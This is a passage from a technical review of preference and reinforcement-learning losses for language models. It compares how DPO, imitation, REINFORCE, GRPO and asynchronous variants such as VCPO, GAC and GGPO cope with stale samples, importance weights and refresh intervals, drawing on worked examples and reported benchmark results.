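How much a second pass over a batch achieves depends on the loss. If a developer stops sampling and trains on one batch until the policy no longer changes, the final policy depends on which version of the model generated the batch under imitation, but in principle not under DPO. Real runs stop much earlier, but each further step on old data moves the policy toward that loss's end point.

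### Where each loss ends on a fixed batch

The earlier prompt has three possible outputs, the best with reward 1, a good one with 0.9 and a bad one with 0. The initial policy, which is also the reference policy, generates them with probabilities 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13, and a later version with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The table shows the probability of the best output after unlimited training on a very large batch sampled from either version, with $\beta=0.1$ for the losses that have a $\beta$.

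| Loss | Batch from the initial policy | Batch from the later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 imitation | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| DPO, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DPO, the higher score always wins | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, no correction and no KL penalty | 0 | 1 |

Both kinds of imitation train the model towards a reweighted version of the policy that generated the batch. For reward-weighted regression, this target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the model has improved since the batch was generated, training on the old batch therefore pulls it back towards a worse policy.

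REINFORCE does worse on the old batch because its update is biased: it averages over $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of the current policy. If the baseline $b$ is the batch's average reward, each step changes an output's logit (its score before normalisation) in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)$$

For the initial policy's batch, this is 0.034 for the best output and 0.070 for the good one. The good output gains probability faster than the best one at every step and eventually takes all of it. Fresh samples would prevent this, because the average reward would approach 0.9 as the good output became common, and the good output's advantage would vanish.

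The bias matters long before that limit. Suppose the model has already reached the later policy by training on other data. The correct gradient raises the best output's logit by 0.048 and slightly lowers the good one's, but the old batch still raises the good output's logit twice as fast as the best one's. Importance ratios can remove this bias in expectation, but they add noise.

### Why the source of the pairs drops out of DPO

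Write $h_\theta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for DPO's implicit reward, and let $\mu$ be any policy that writes pairs. If people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_{12}=\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_{y_1,y_2}\mu(y_1)\,\mu(y_2)\Big[p_{12}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)\big)+(1-p_{12})\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_2)-h_\theta(y_1)\big)\Big]$$

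Each bracket is the log-likelihood of a coin with bias $p_{12}$, and it is highest when the predicted bias equals $p_{12}$, so that

$$h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The policy $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ satisfies this for every pair. It is optimal for every term in the sum, so the weights $\mu(y_1)\mu(y_2)$ don't change the solution as long as none is zero. If $\mu$ never produces some output, the loss doesn't determine that output's probability, as in the proof by Song and colleagues.

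Outputs that $\mu$ rarely writes cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose three outputs are equally good and $\mu$ writes them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Of 1,000 labelled pairs, about 490 compare the two common outputs, and only about 20 compare the rare output with a common one. The standard error is about 0.09 for the estimated reward gap between the two common outputs, and about 0.45 for the gap between the rare output and the common ones. DPO divides rewards by $\beta$ to get log-probabilities, so with $\beta=0.1$ an error of 0.45 makes the rare output about 90 times too likely or too unlikely relative to the common ones.

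The argument also assumes that the model can represent $\pi^*$. If it can't, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, so the weights on the pairs affect the result. Training on a batch from an old policy then makes the model most accurate on the outputs that the old policy generated.

Labels cause the most common departure from the theory. In online DPO, a reward model usually ranks the outputs and the higher score always wins, so $p_{12}=1$ however small the difference in score. The loss then keeps falling as the gap in $h_\theta$ widens, and no finite gap minimizes it. As a result, $\beta$ no longer fixes a balance between reward and closeness to the reference policy. Human labels have the same effect when each pair has only one label. Even if only 69% of readers would choose the message about the early shift, a dataset with one reader's choice records that choice as a win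 with probability 1.

### What the negative gradient adds

DPO also reaches its end point differently from imitation. In another example, outputs A and B are equally good and C is poor. The current policy assigns them probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and the batch contains a pair in which A beat C. If each output has its own independent logit, one unit of training changes the logits as follows.

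| Part of the loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A (imitation) | +0.70 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| Lower C (negative gradient) | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Both together | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Lowering C's probability frees probability for the other outputs, and most of it goes to A because A is already more probable than B. If C had a probability of 0.001, lowering it would free almost nothing. A negative gradient is therefore most useful on poor outputs that the model still produces, which is a reason to prefer fresh rejected outputs.

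Tajwar and colleagues relate this behaviour to two directions of the KL divergence. Let the target $\pi^*$ give A and B 0.45 each and C 0.10. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes an output's log-probability, apart from a normalising constant, by

$$\text{forward, } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi):\quad \eta\,(\pi^*-\pi)$$

$$\text{reverse, } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*):\quad \eta\,\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)\Big]$$

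With $\eta=1$ the two steps lead to different policies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| After a forward-KL step | 0.437 | 0.093 | 0.470 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 0.518 | 0.067 | 0.415 |
| Target | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it concentrates probability on a good output the policy already writes. Forward KL is mode-covering, so it spreads probability over all the good outputs. After one step, reverse KL has less probability on the poor output and therefore a higher average reward, but the good output the policy already wrote has overshot its target probability and the other good output has barely moved. Both directions eventually reach the target, so the difference matters for runs that stop early.

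Tajwar and colleagues prove that offline imitation follows a forward KL divergence, while reinforcement learning on fresh samples follows a regularised reverse KL. Imitation of fresh, filtered samples also follows the reverse KL, so the age of the data can change which divergence an imitation loss follows. For contrastive losses such as DPO, they prove only that, for a suitable choice of pairs, a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected outputs at least as fast as imitation does. A given dataset may not contain such pairs.

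### Imitation and contrastive losses on fixed data

To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues compared losses without fresh sampling. In their artificial problem with ten-token outputs, they trained with best-of-N imitation, reward-weighted regression and IPO, a relative of DPO that sets a finite target for the gap between two outputs. IPO produced better policies than either form of imitation. When they added a term to the best-of-N loss that lowers the probability of the poor output, best-of-N imitation performed about as well as IPO. This is good evidence that the negative gradient itself helps, since the rest of the best-of-N loss stayed the same.

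The advantage was smaller under an easier reward, for which the starting policy already wrote nearly ideal tokens. With that reward and only one token per output, best-of-N beat IPO.

The language-model results were similar. In Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter outputs than imitation of the preferred answers. The two methods performed about the same in Mode Length, where good outputs were common from the start. DPO also gained more on two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B. Combining DPO with fresh samples improved results further on the two hard length tasks, so the negative gradient and on-policy data each helped.

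DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable. This happened on AlpacaFarm, where other outputs became more probable instead. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more probable. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model used with UltraFeedback and to its answer pairs, which came from models of different ability and so had less in common. In the artificial problem, IPO raised the probability of the preferred outputs when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many.

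Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the fall through the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\partial L/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

As the rejected output becomes rare, this ratio grows without limit, and Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected outputs. The formula exaggerates the imbalance, because a network's parameters act on log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. If the logits were independent, as in the table above, the preferred output's probability could only rise. The fall in that probability has to come from shared parameters, and Yan and colleagues do note that the two outputs often have many tokens in common.

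Their simulation trained a small network on the same preferences for up to 2,000 passes, using four prompts and ten possible outputs. The preferred outputs first gained probability, then lost it to outputs that were in no pair. The problem was mild when both outputs in a pair started with a probability of 0.12, representing on-policy data, and the best output peaked at about 0.6. It was worse when outputs started at 0.02, representing off-policy data. These starting probabilities don't measure age in gradient steps, but many passes over a fresh pair also make its rejected output rare, so reuse may gradually create the off-policy case.

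### The refresh interval in summarisation

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared several losses in summarisation runs of 256 steps, with refresh intervals $S$ from 1 to 64 steps. At $S=64$, the model draws new samples only four times per run.

| Loss | Fully on-policy ($S=1$) | Longer refresh intervals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Best of the methods | Large losses |
| RLOO | Learns | Large losses |
| Best-of-2 imitation | Learns | Performance also falls |
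| Online DPO | Slightly behind PPO | Keeps most of its performance, and still learns at $S=64$ |

RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Noukhovitch and colleagues modified RLOO to tolerate old samples, but this variant still lost much of its performance.

Online DPO draws two summaries per prompt. To check whether the second summary explained its tolerance of old samples, the researchers also tested best-of-2 imitation, which draws two as well. Best-of-2 was less tolerant, so they credit Online DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected outputs instead. Lowering the probability of rejected outputs can't be the whole explanation, because PPO and RLOO also lower the probability of poor outputs and are less tolerant than Online DPO.

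The limit on imitation from a fixed policy also doesn't easily explain the best-of-2 result. At $S=16$ the run has 16 rounds, and 16 perfect rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 65,536 samples once. Noukhovitch and colleagues gave this method a third of the other methods' learning rate because it overfitted quickly, so each round probably stopped far short of its target. The lower learning rate also makes the comparison with DPO less exact.

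Older samples slowed PPO but didn't shift its curve of win rate against KL divergence. A PPO run with old data may therefore need more steps to reach a given win rate, but not a larger departure from the starting model. Every run stopped at 256 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would close the gap.

Using a larger reward model did not make training more tolerant of long intervals, although using a larger policy did. Noukhovitch and colleagues fixed the policy at 410 million parameters and tried reward models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion. With the larger reward models, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence, but at $S=64$ the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. More accurate scores apparently can't make up for samples that no longer represent the policy.

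When the delay is only one step, the choice of loss hardly affects how much old data reduces performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chat assistant, and GPT-4o compared its answers with human-written ones. Online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with or without the delay, and PPO won 52.6% with it and 53.0% without.

### The refresh interval in mathematics and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, they used problems with checkable answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, a reward model scored several answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The chat columns below show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 under two judges.

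| Training | Math500 accuracy | Chat, GPT-4 judge | Chat, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, $S=100$ | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, $S=10$ | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO, $S=5$ | – | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Online DPO, $S=1$ | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO, $S=1$ | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Most of the gain over offline training came from refreshing the samples at all. The mathematics scores have standard errors of about 1.2 points, so the differences between intervals of 1, 10 and 100 steps could be noise. In chat, $S=10$ beat $S=5$ under one judge and lost to it under the other.

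The offline chat run's large deficit may be due as much to repeated samples as to old ones. Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 1,500 steps amount to 48 passes over the prompts. Offline training would reuse the same stored pairs in every pass.

The instability at $S=100$ in chat has several possible causes too. One pass over the prompts took about 32 steps, so the model went through them about three times before the samples came from a newer policy. In mathematics there were far more prompts. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a much smaller epsilon in Adam, the optimiser. Epsilon is a constant that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising it made sudden collapses less common. They describe $S=100$ as too unstable with their chat settings, which leaves open whether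 other settings would have worked.

The mathematics runs give some evidence that fresh pairs limit the fall in the probability of preferred outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues added an imitation term for the correct solution to online and semi-online DPO, and it brought no benefit. They explain that the probabilities of the preferred solutions had not fallen much anyway, which fits the simulation by Yan and colleagues, where the fall was mild with on-policy data.

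### Refreshing the reference policy as well

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed for chat but updated it during the online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics. When they kept it fixed for mathematics too, the solutions from online DPO became extremely short and validation reward fell. Early in training, short solutions were more often correct than long ones, so the preferred solutions tended to be short, and an unstable run could exaggerate this preference. In the stable runs, solutions gradually became longer.

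The DPO gradient suggests why a moving reference changes training so much. With $m=h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$, it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

If the reference is a copy of the current model, $m$ is 0 and every pair gets the same weight, $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. With a fixed reference, $m$ reflects all the drift since the start of the run, summed over hundreds of tokens, so even a new pair can have a large positive or negative $m$ and get a weight near 0 or 1. Such uneven weights might contribute to the collapse, although no experiment here tests this.

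At $S=1$, the mathematics runs synchronized the reference model with the policy at every step, so the weight was always one half. Online DPO then becomes a plain policy gradient that raises the log-probability of one correct solution and lowers that of one incorrect solution with equal weight. It is therefore unsurprising that online DPO performed similarly to GRPO (58.7% against 58.1%).

In the mathematics runs, the refresh interval controls the age of both the samples and the reference. A run with $S=100$ has older samples than an online run, but its reference also stays fixed for 100 steps at a time, which limits how far the model moves. These two effects could partly offset each other, so the similar results across intervals don't prove that old samples are harmless by themselves.

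### Why extra passes restrain imitation but not DPO

Two findings on sample reuse seem to conflict. Tajwar and colleagues found that making many passes over a batch kept the model trained with best-of-N close to the policy that generated the batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, in their summarisation runs, extra online DPO updates led to a higher KL divergence from the starting model at the same win rate.

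The findings concern different distances from the sampling policy, and the two losses also lead to different final policies. In best-of-4 imitation, extra passes can move the model no further than the distribution of winners, whose KL divergence from the sampling policy is at most 0.64, unless the model starts to memorise. A model that memorises still concentrates on texts that the old policy wrote.

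Online DPO has no such stopping point when the higher-scoring output is always labeled as preferred. Each pass widens the gap between the two outputs, even if the reward model found them almost equally good. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ only slows this down. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 only after the log-ratio of the two outputs has moved by 20, which changes their probability ratio by a factor of almost 500 million. Extra passes can therefore push the model far from its reference policy for a small gain in reward, and some of the probability may go to unscored outputs.

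DPO would have a finite target if the labels expressed the size of a preference, as in the preference distillation that Kim and colleagues tested. In theory, extra passes would then converge on a fixed gap.

### Old text with feedback from a teacher

Distillation experiments test more directly how the direction of the KL divergence affects a loss's tolerance of old samples. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a stronger teacher model supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. In *AsyncOPD*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and measured the student's accuracy on competition problems with checkable answers.

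In these experiments, the student trained on text it had generated 0 to 128 batches earlier. Each batch was used for four gradient steps, so the longest delay was about 512 steps. Runs lasted 200 batches, and at the longest delay the first 128 all came from the untrained student. The data was far older than in the DPO experiments, apart from the offline runs.

Reverse KL was more accurate than forward KL with no delay, but its accuracy fell faster as the delay grew and eventually dropped below that of forward KL. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, which do not change as the student learns, so a stored list of the teacher's most probable tokens at a given position stays correct. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so tokens sampled from an older version of the student come from the wrong distribution.

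Imitation does poorly with old samples even though, like distillation, it follows a forward KL divergence. This is because imitation copies a filtered version of the old policy, so its target is as old as the samples. The distilled student copies a fixed teacher, so its target stays the same however old the samples are.

The first comparison changed more than the direction of the KL divergence, because the forward version used a list of likely tokens and the reverse version used sampled tokens with a PPO-style loss. Kang and colleagues then varied the PPO-style loss. For a stored token, the reverse-KL advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training can keep the value computed when the student generated the text or recompute it with the current student.

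Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.4 and the student gave it 0.1 when it generated the sample. The frozen advantage is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the student has since learned to give the token 0.4, the recomputed advantage is 0 and no longer changes the token's probability. The frozen advantage still pushes the probability up, and the importance ratio of 4 increases that advantage to about 5.5. Clipping limits this error, and it helped the frozen version.

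The recomputed version without clipping was the least sensitive to delay. On AMC, one of the three competitions, the frozen version without clipping dropped about 8 percentage points for each doubling of the delay, and the recomputed version with clipping dropped about 4. Two loss functions other researchers designed for asynchronous reinforcement learning did not improve on the recomputed version without clipping.

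DPO has a similar property, because it recalculates the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from the current policy each time it uses a pair. Once the model separates the two outputs clearly, the pair has less influence. PPO and RLOO keep using the advantage calculated at sampling time. This difference may help explain why online DPO worked better with long refresh intervals in the summarisation runs, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

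Recomputing works only for tokens that the teacher has scored. If the system stores scores only for the old student's most probable tokens, the list may omit a token that is probable under the current student, and reweighting cannot supply the missing score. Sampled tokens avoid this bias because importance ratios can correct them on average, but a single sample per position is noisy. Kang and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling several candidate next tokens at each position and scoring them all with the teacher. Four candidates clearly improved accuracy at long delays, and 16 or 64 did about as well as four. In preference training, the same step would take much more computation, since a reward model usually needs a complete answer for each candidate token. The correction also applies only to the next token. The preceding text still comes from the old student, and the current student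 may be unlikely to generate it.

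## Importance weights and long delays between sampling and training

A weight for each token leaves the text before that token uncorrected. Correcting for that text too requires one weight for the whole output. Without a KL penalty, the policy gradient is an average over outputs that the current policy writes, and multiplying and dividing by the sampling policy's probability turns it into an average over old outputs:

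$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w(y)\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\rho_1\times\rho_2\times\dots\times\rho_L$$

The importance weight $w$ is the product of the importance ratios of all $L$ tokens. The identity holds for samples of any age, as long as the old policy gives nonzero probability to every output the current policy can produce. In the earlier three-output example, the weights are about 2.9 for the best output, 0.64 for the good one and 0.38 for the bad one, and they remove the bias that made REINFORCE favour the good output.

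### Why the correction fails for long outputs

If the current policy makes every token 1% more probable than the old one did, a 500-token output has an importance weight of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If every token is 1% less probable, the weight is about 0.007. Either change would be hard to notice in any single token.

In real outputs, some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose each is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance. The weight then averages exactly 1 at any length, but its mean square is $1.0025^L$, which is 3.5 for 500 tokens and 148 for 2,000. At 2,000 tokens the median weight is only 0.08, so the average comes mostly from a few very large weights. The gradient is still correct on average over many batches, but in any one batch it depends mostly on whether the batch includes an output with a large weight.

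The effective sample size (ESS) measures this. It estimates how many equally weighted samples would give an equally noisy gradient:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For four outputs with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6, the effective sample size is $7.5^2/36.75$, or about 1.5. The last output has 80% of the total weight, and the other three hardly affect the update. With the random ratios above, the effective size of a large batch is about 29% of its actual size at 500 tokens and less than 1% at 2,000. The estimate assumes that the weights and gradients are only weakly correlated.

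Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the ESS while training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with samples up to ten steps old. The ESS fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy rose sharply, and accuracy collapsed. They found the same order of events on GSM8K.

Long outputs can reduce the effective sample size (ESS) even at age zero, because of the numerical mismatch between the generating and training programs. Huang and colleagues reported an on-policy ESS of 55% of the batch on a task with outputs of up to 12,288 tokens, compared with 100% on mathematics with outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The two tasks ran on different hardware, so length may not explain the whole difference.

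### What weights cannot recover

Reweighting changes how much each sampled output counts, but it can't add outputs that the old policy never produced. Suppose a good output has probability 0.001 under the old policy and 0.3 under the current one, so its weight is 300. A batch of 100 old samples will probably miss it, and if the batch contains it, that one output can easily outweigh the other 99. If the old policy could not produce it at all, for instance because the sampler excluded improbable tokens, no number of old samples will include it.

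A high ESS does not rule this problem out. Suppose the policy has moved 99% of its probability to a new kind of answer absent from the batch, and each of four old outputs now has weight 0.01. The ESS is still 4 out of 4, because it depends only on the weights' relative sizes. The average weight is a better warning here, because it should be close to 1 and has fallen to 0.01.

### What clipping keeps and removes

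PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token instead of the product of the ratios over all tokens, and they limit each ratio's effect by clipping. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient kept | Gradient kept | Gradient removed |
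| Negative | Gradient removed | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |

Clipping removes the gradient when the policy has moved far enough in the direction that the sample supports. It keeps the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way, so training can restore a good token that has become too rare. But when a poor token has become much more probable, the importance ratio multiplies its gradient and has no upper limit. He, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that this leaves the size of ordinary GRPO's updates poorly controlled.

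Clipping also limits learning from good tokens that are rare. If the upper limit on the ratio is 1.2, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3 and gets no gradient, even though the policy still almost never produces it. A token that started at 0.9 can't reach the limit, so clipping never stops it from rising. In fresh samples, every ratio starts at about 1, so a rare token contributes at least once, but in old samples, updates on other data may have pushed its ratio past the limit before its first use.

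Other methods limit the weight of the whole output. They can cap large weights, discard the outputs that have them, or scale down the weights of all the outputs for a prompt together. He et al. propose the last of these, group mass capping (GMC-GRPO), which acts only when the average weight for a prompt exceeds a limit. The table applies each method to the four weights above.

| Treatment | Resulting weights | ESS |
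|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6 | 1.5 |
| Cap each weight at 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 2.6 |
| Discard outputs with a weight above 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3.0 |
| Scale the group to an average of 1.2 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 3.84 | 1.5 |

Discarding gives the most even weights but removes the output whose probability has grown most since sampling. Scaling all the group's weights by the same factor leaves the effective sample size (ESS) unchanged and makes the update smaller without changing its direction. Making the weights more even reduces noise but adds bias, so a higher ESS after clipping does not mean a more accurate gradient.

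### Where the delay comes from

In an asynchronous system, a sample ages at several stages. A worker copies the current parameters and writes a group of outputs for one prompt. The group then waits for scoring, and then in a queue until the optimiser takes it. If the optimiser makes one update per minute, a group that spends five minutes being written, one being scored and two in the queue is eight steps old when training uses it.

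All the outputs in such a group wait for the slowest one, so one long answer can make several short ones stale. Across prompts, longer answers tend to arrive later. Rejecting outputs above a maximum age limits staleness, but it discards long answers more often than short ones, which He and colleagues warn can bias the model towards brevity.

The age of a finished group, measured in steps, increases only when the optimiser updates the model. Groups therefore get no older while the optimiser is idle because too few have arrived to fill a batch. They do age when generation outpaces training and a queue builds up, so adding generating processors can make the data older without making training faster.

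Only moderate delays are needed to keep the hardware busy. Huang and colleagues found that the gain in speed levels off by a delay of 10 steps, and *GAC* puts that point at 16 steps for most systems. Tests at 100 steps or more mainly show how far beyond these delays a method still works.

### Methods for long delays

M2PO, from *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025), drops tokens from the loss until a measure of the spread of the importance weights falls below a threshold, according to Huang and colleagues.

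Variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, caps each output's weight at 8 and adjusts the learning rate to the ESS:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share of this batch}}{\text{ESS share on-policy}}}$$

An ESS of 1.5 out of 4 reduces the learning rate to about 62% of its normal value if on-policy batches keep their full size. VCPO also replaces the usual reward baseline with one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

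$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of output $i$'s log-probability. Outputs with large weights and large gradients cause most of the noise, so they influence the baseline most. Each of the two changes improved stability by itself, and together they worked best. Fixing the learning rate at a tenth of its usual size also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

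*GAC* adjusts the update after the gradient has been computed. In synchronous training, successive gradients are nearly orthogonal. With old samples they can line up, so the model keeps moving in the same direction and overshoots. GAC measures the cosine similarity between successive gradients. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that is parallel to the previous one, and if the similarity is very high, GAC skips the update. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a similarity of 0.5 would cut the parallel part to a fifth of its size.

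Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, do without importance weights. Their method, GGPO, computes an adjusted reward for each of the $m$ outputs to a prompt:

$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad L=\beta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)-\frac1m\sum_i R_i$$

The loss is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal, as they are under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the example with two messages, where $\beta=1$ and the optimal policy writes the better message with probability 0.53, both adjusted rewards are 0.24. As in DPO, the sampling policy determines which outputs the loss compares, but it doesn't change the solution when coverage is complete.

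Even without importance weights in the update, the old samples must cover the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Zhang and Zhang prove that the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the expected loss for very large groups, multiplied by the largest ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ over whole outputs. This ratio can be enormous for long outputs, so a small loss on old data may guarantee very little about how close the policy is to the optimum.

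### Scores at different delays

The table shows the main results. The delays are upper limits for VCPO, fixed lags for GAC and M2PO, and ranges of ages within a refresh interval of 128 for GGPO and the last row.

| Method | Model and test | Delay in steps | Accuracy | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Up to 10 | 71.6% | 72.0% (on-policy) |
| VCPO | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 with tools | Up to 2 | 27.8% | 26.7% (on-policy) |
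| GAC | Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics tests | 16 | 53.7% | 53.8% (on-policy) |
| M2PO | Qwen3-8B, the same seven tests | 16 | 49.8% | 53.8% (on-policy) |
| GGPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, five mathematics tests | 0–127 | 46.4% | 46.6% (ages 0–7) |
| GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same five tests | 0–127 | 39.0% | 42.6% (ages 0–7) |

VCPO used 31% less processor time than on-policy training on MATH-500 and 60% less on the tool-use task, where outputs were much longer. It also stayed stable with Qwen2.5-7B at delays of up to 128 steps and matched on-policy performance.

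GGPO's accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% at every refresh interval from 8 to 128. At the longest interval, capping token-level weights raised GRPO's accuracy only from 39.0% to 40.7%. However, GGPO also replaced its reference policy every 160 steps, and with a fixed reference its accuracy at an interval of 8 was 33.0%. Its tolerance of old samples therefore comes from a training recipe that requires updating the reference policy.

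Zhang and Zhang also trained on a fixed pool of samples. Within 160 steps, the ESS for GGPO had fallen below a thousandth of the batch, or about two outputs out of 2,048. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 33.0% at the start to 59.8% at step 240, then declined. A very low ESS means that importance-weighted training on that data would be extremely noisy, but training on it with another loss may still improve the model.

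### How the learning rate sets the limit

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval and the learning rate together, using ordinary GRPO without special corrections. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and recorded when the average reward fell abruptly. The results were the same for both sizes.

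| Refresh interval (S) | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 160 | Step 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Additional runs with the larger model narrowed the boundary to between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Doubling the refresh interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate.

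This makes sense if distance from the sampling policy is what matters. Adam-family optimisers rescale gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the parameters, and $S\eta$ approximates the furthest the model can get before new samples arrive. The convergence bound that He and colleagues derive for their own method has a similar form, with a delay term that grows with the fourth power of learning rate times delay. That bound concerns the average gradient size and doesn't predict collapse.

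Among runs that collapsed, the step at which they did so depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Some of this exactness comes from rounding, because Song and colleagues could register a collapse only at the next refresh. With $S=32$, a collapse recorded at step 160 could have happened up to 31 steps earlier. For Qwen3-8B, tested only at $S=16$, the product was twice as large. Most settings had a single run, but three repeats of the larger Llama model at $S=32$ gave the same collapse times.

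A lower learning rate can thus postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $S=32$, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from step 32 to step 320, and a developer who stopped at step 300 would have judged the setting safe. Lowering the learning rate to stay below the boundary also reduces progress per step. If the reduction is proportional, halving the rate to allow twice the interval doubles the number of steps needed, so the longer interval saves time only if it makes each step more than twice as fast.

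### Why the papers disagree

A method that is stable in one study can fail in another. When Huang and colleagues tested M2PO with Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K at a maximum delay of 12, it sometimes dropped nearly all tokens from the loss, and accuracy fell sharply. In *GAC*, M2PO scored somewhat higher than plain GRPO for every model at a delay of 16. Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO was less stable in their tests because they mixed samples of different ages, including outputs written partly by one version of the model and partly by the next, instead of using a fixed delay. They also ran GSM8K on older graphics processors, on which numerical mismatch alone can cause collapse.

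VCPO and GAC did much worse when He and colleagues tested them in a simulation with average delays of about 140 to 160 steps, where longer answers arrived later. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with several sampled answers per question. TIC-GRPO, an earlier method, discards whole outputs with large weights.

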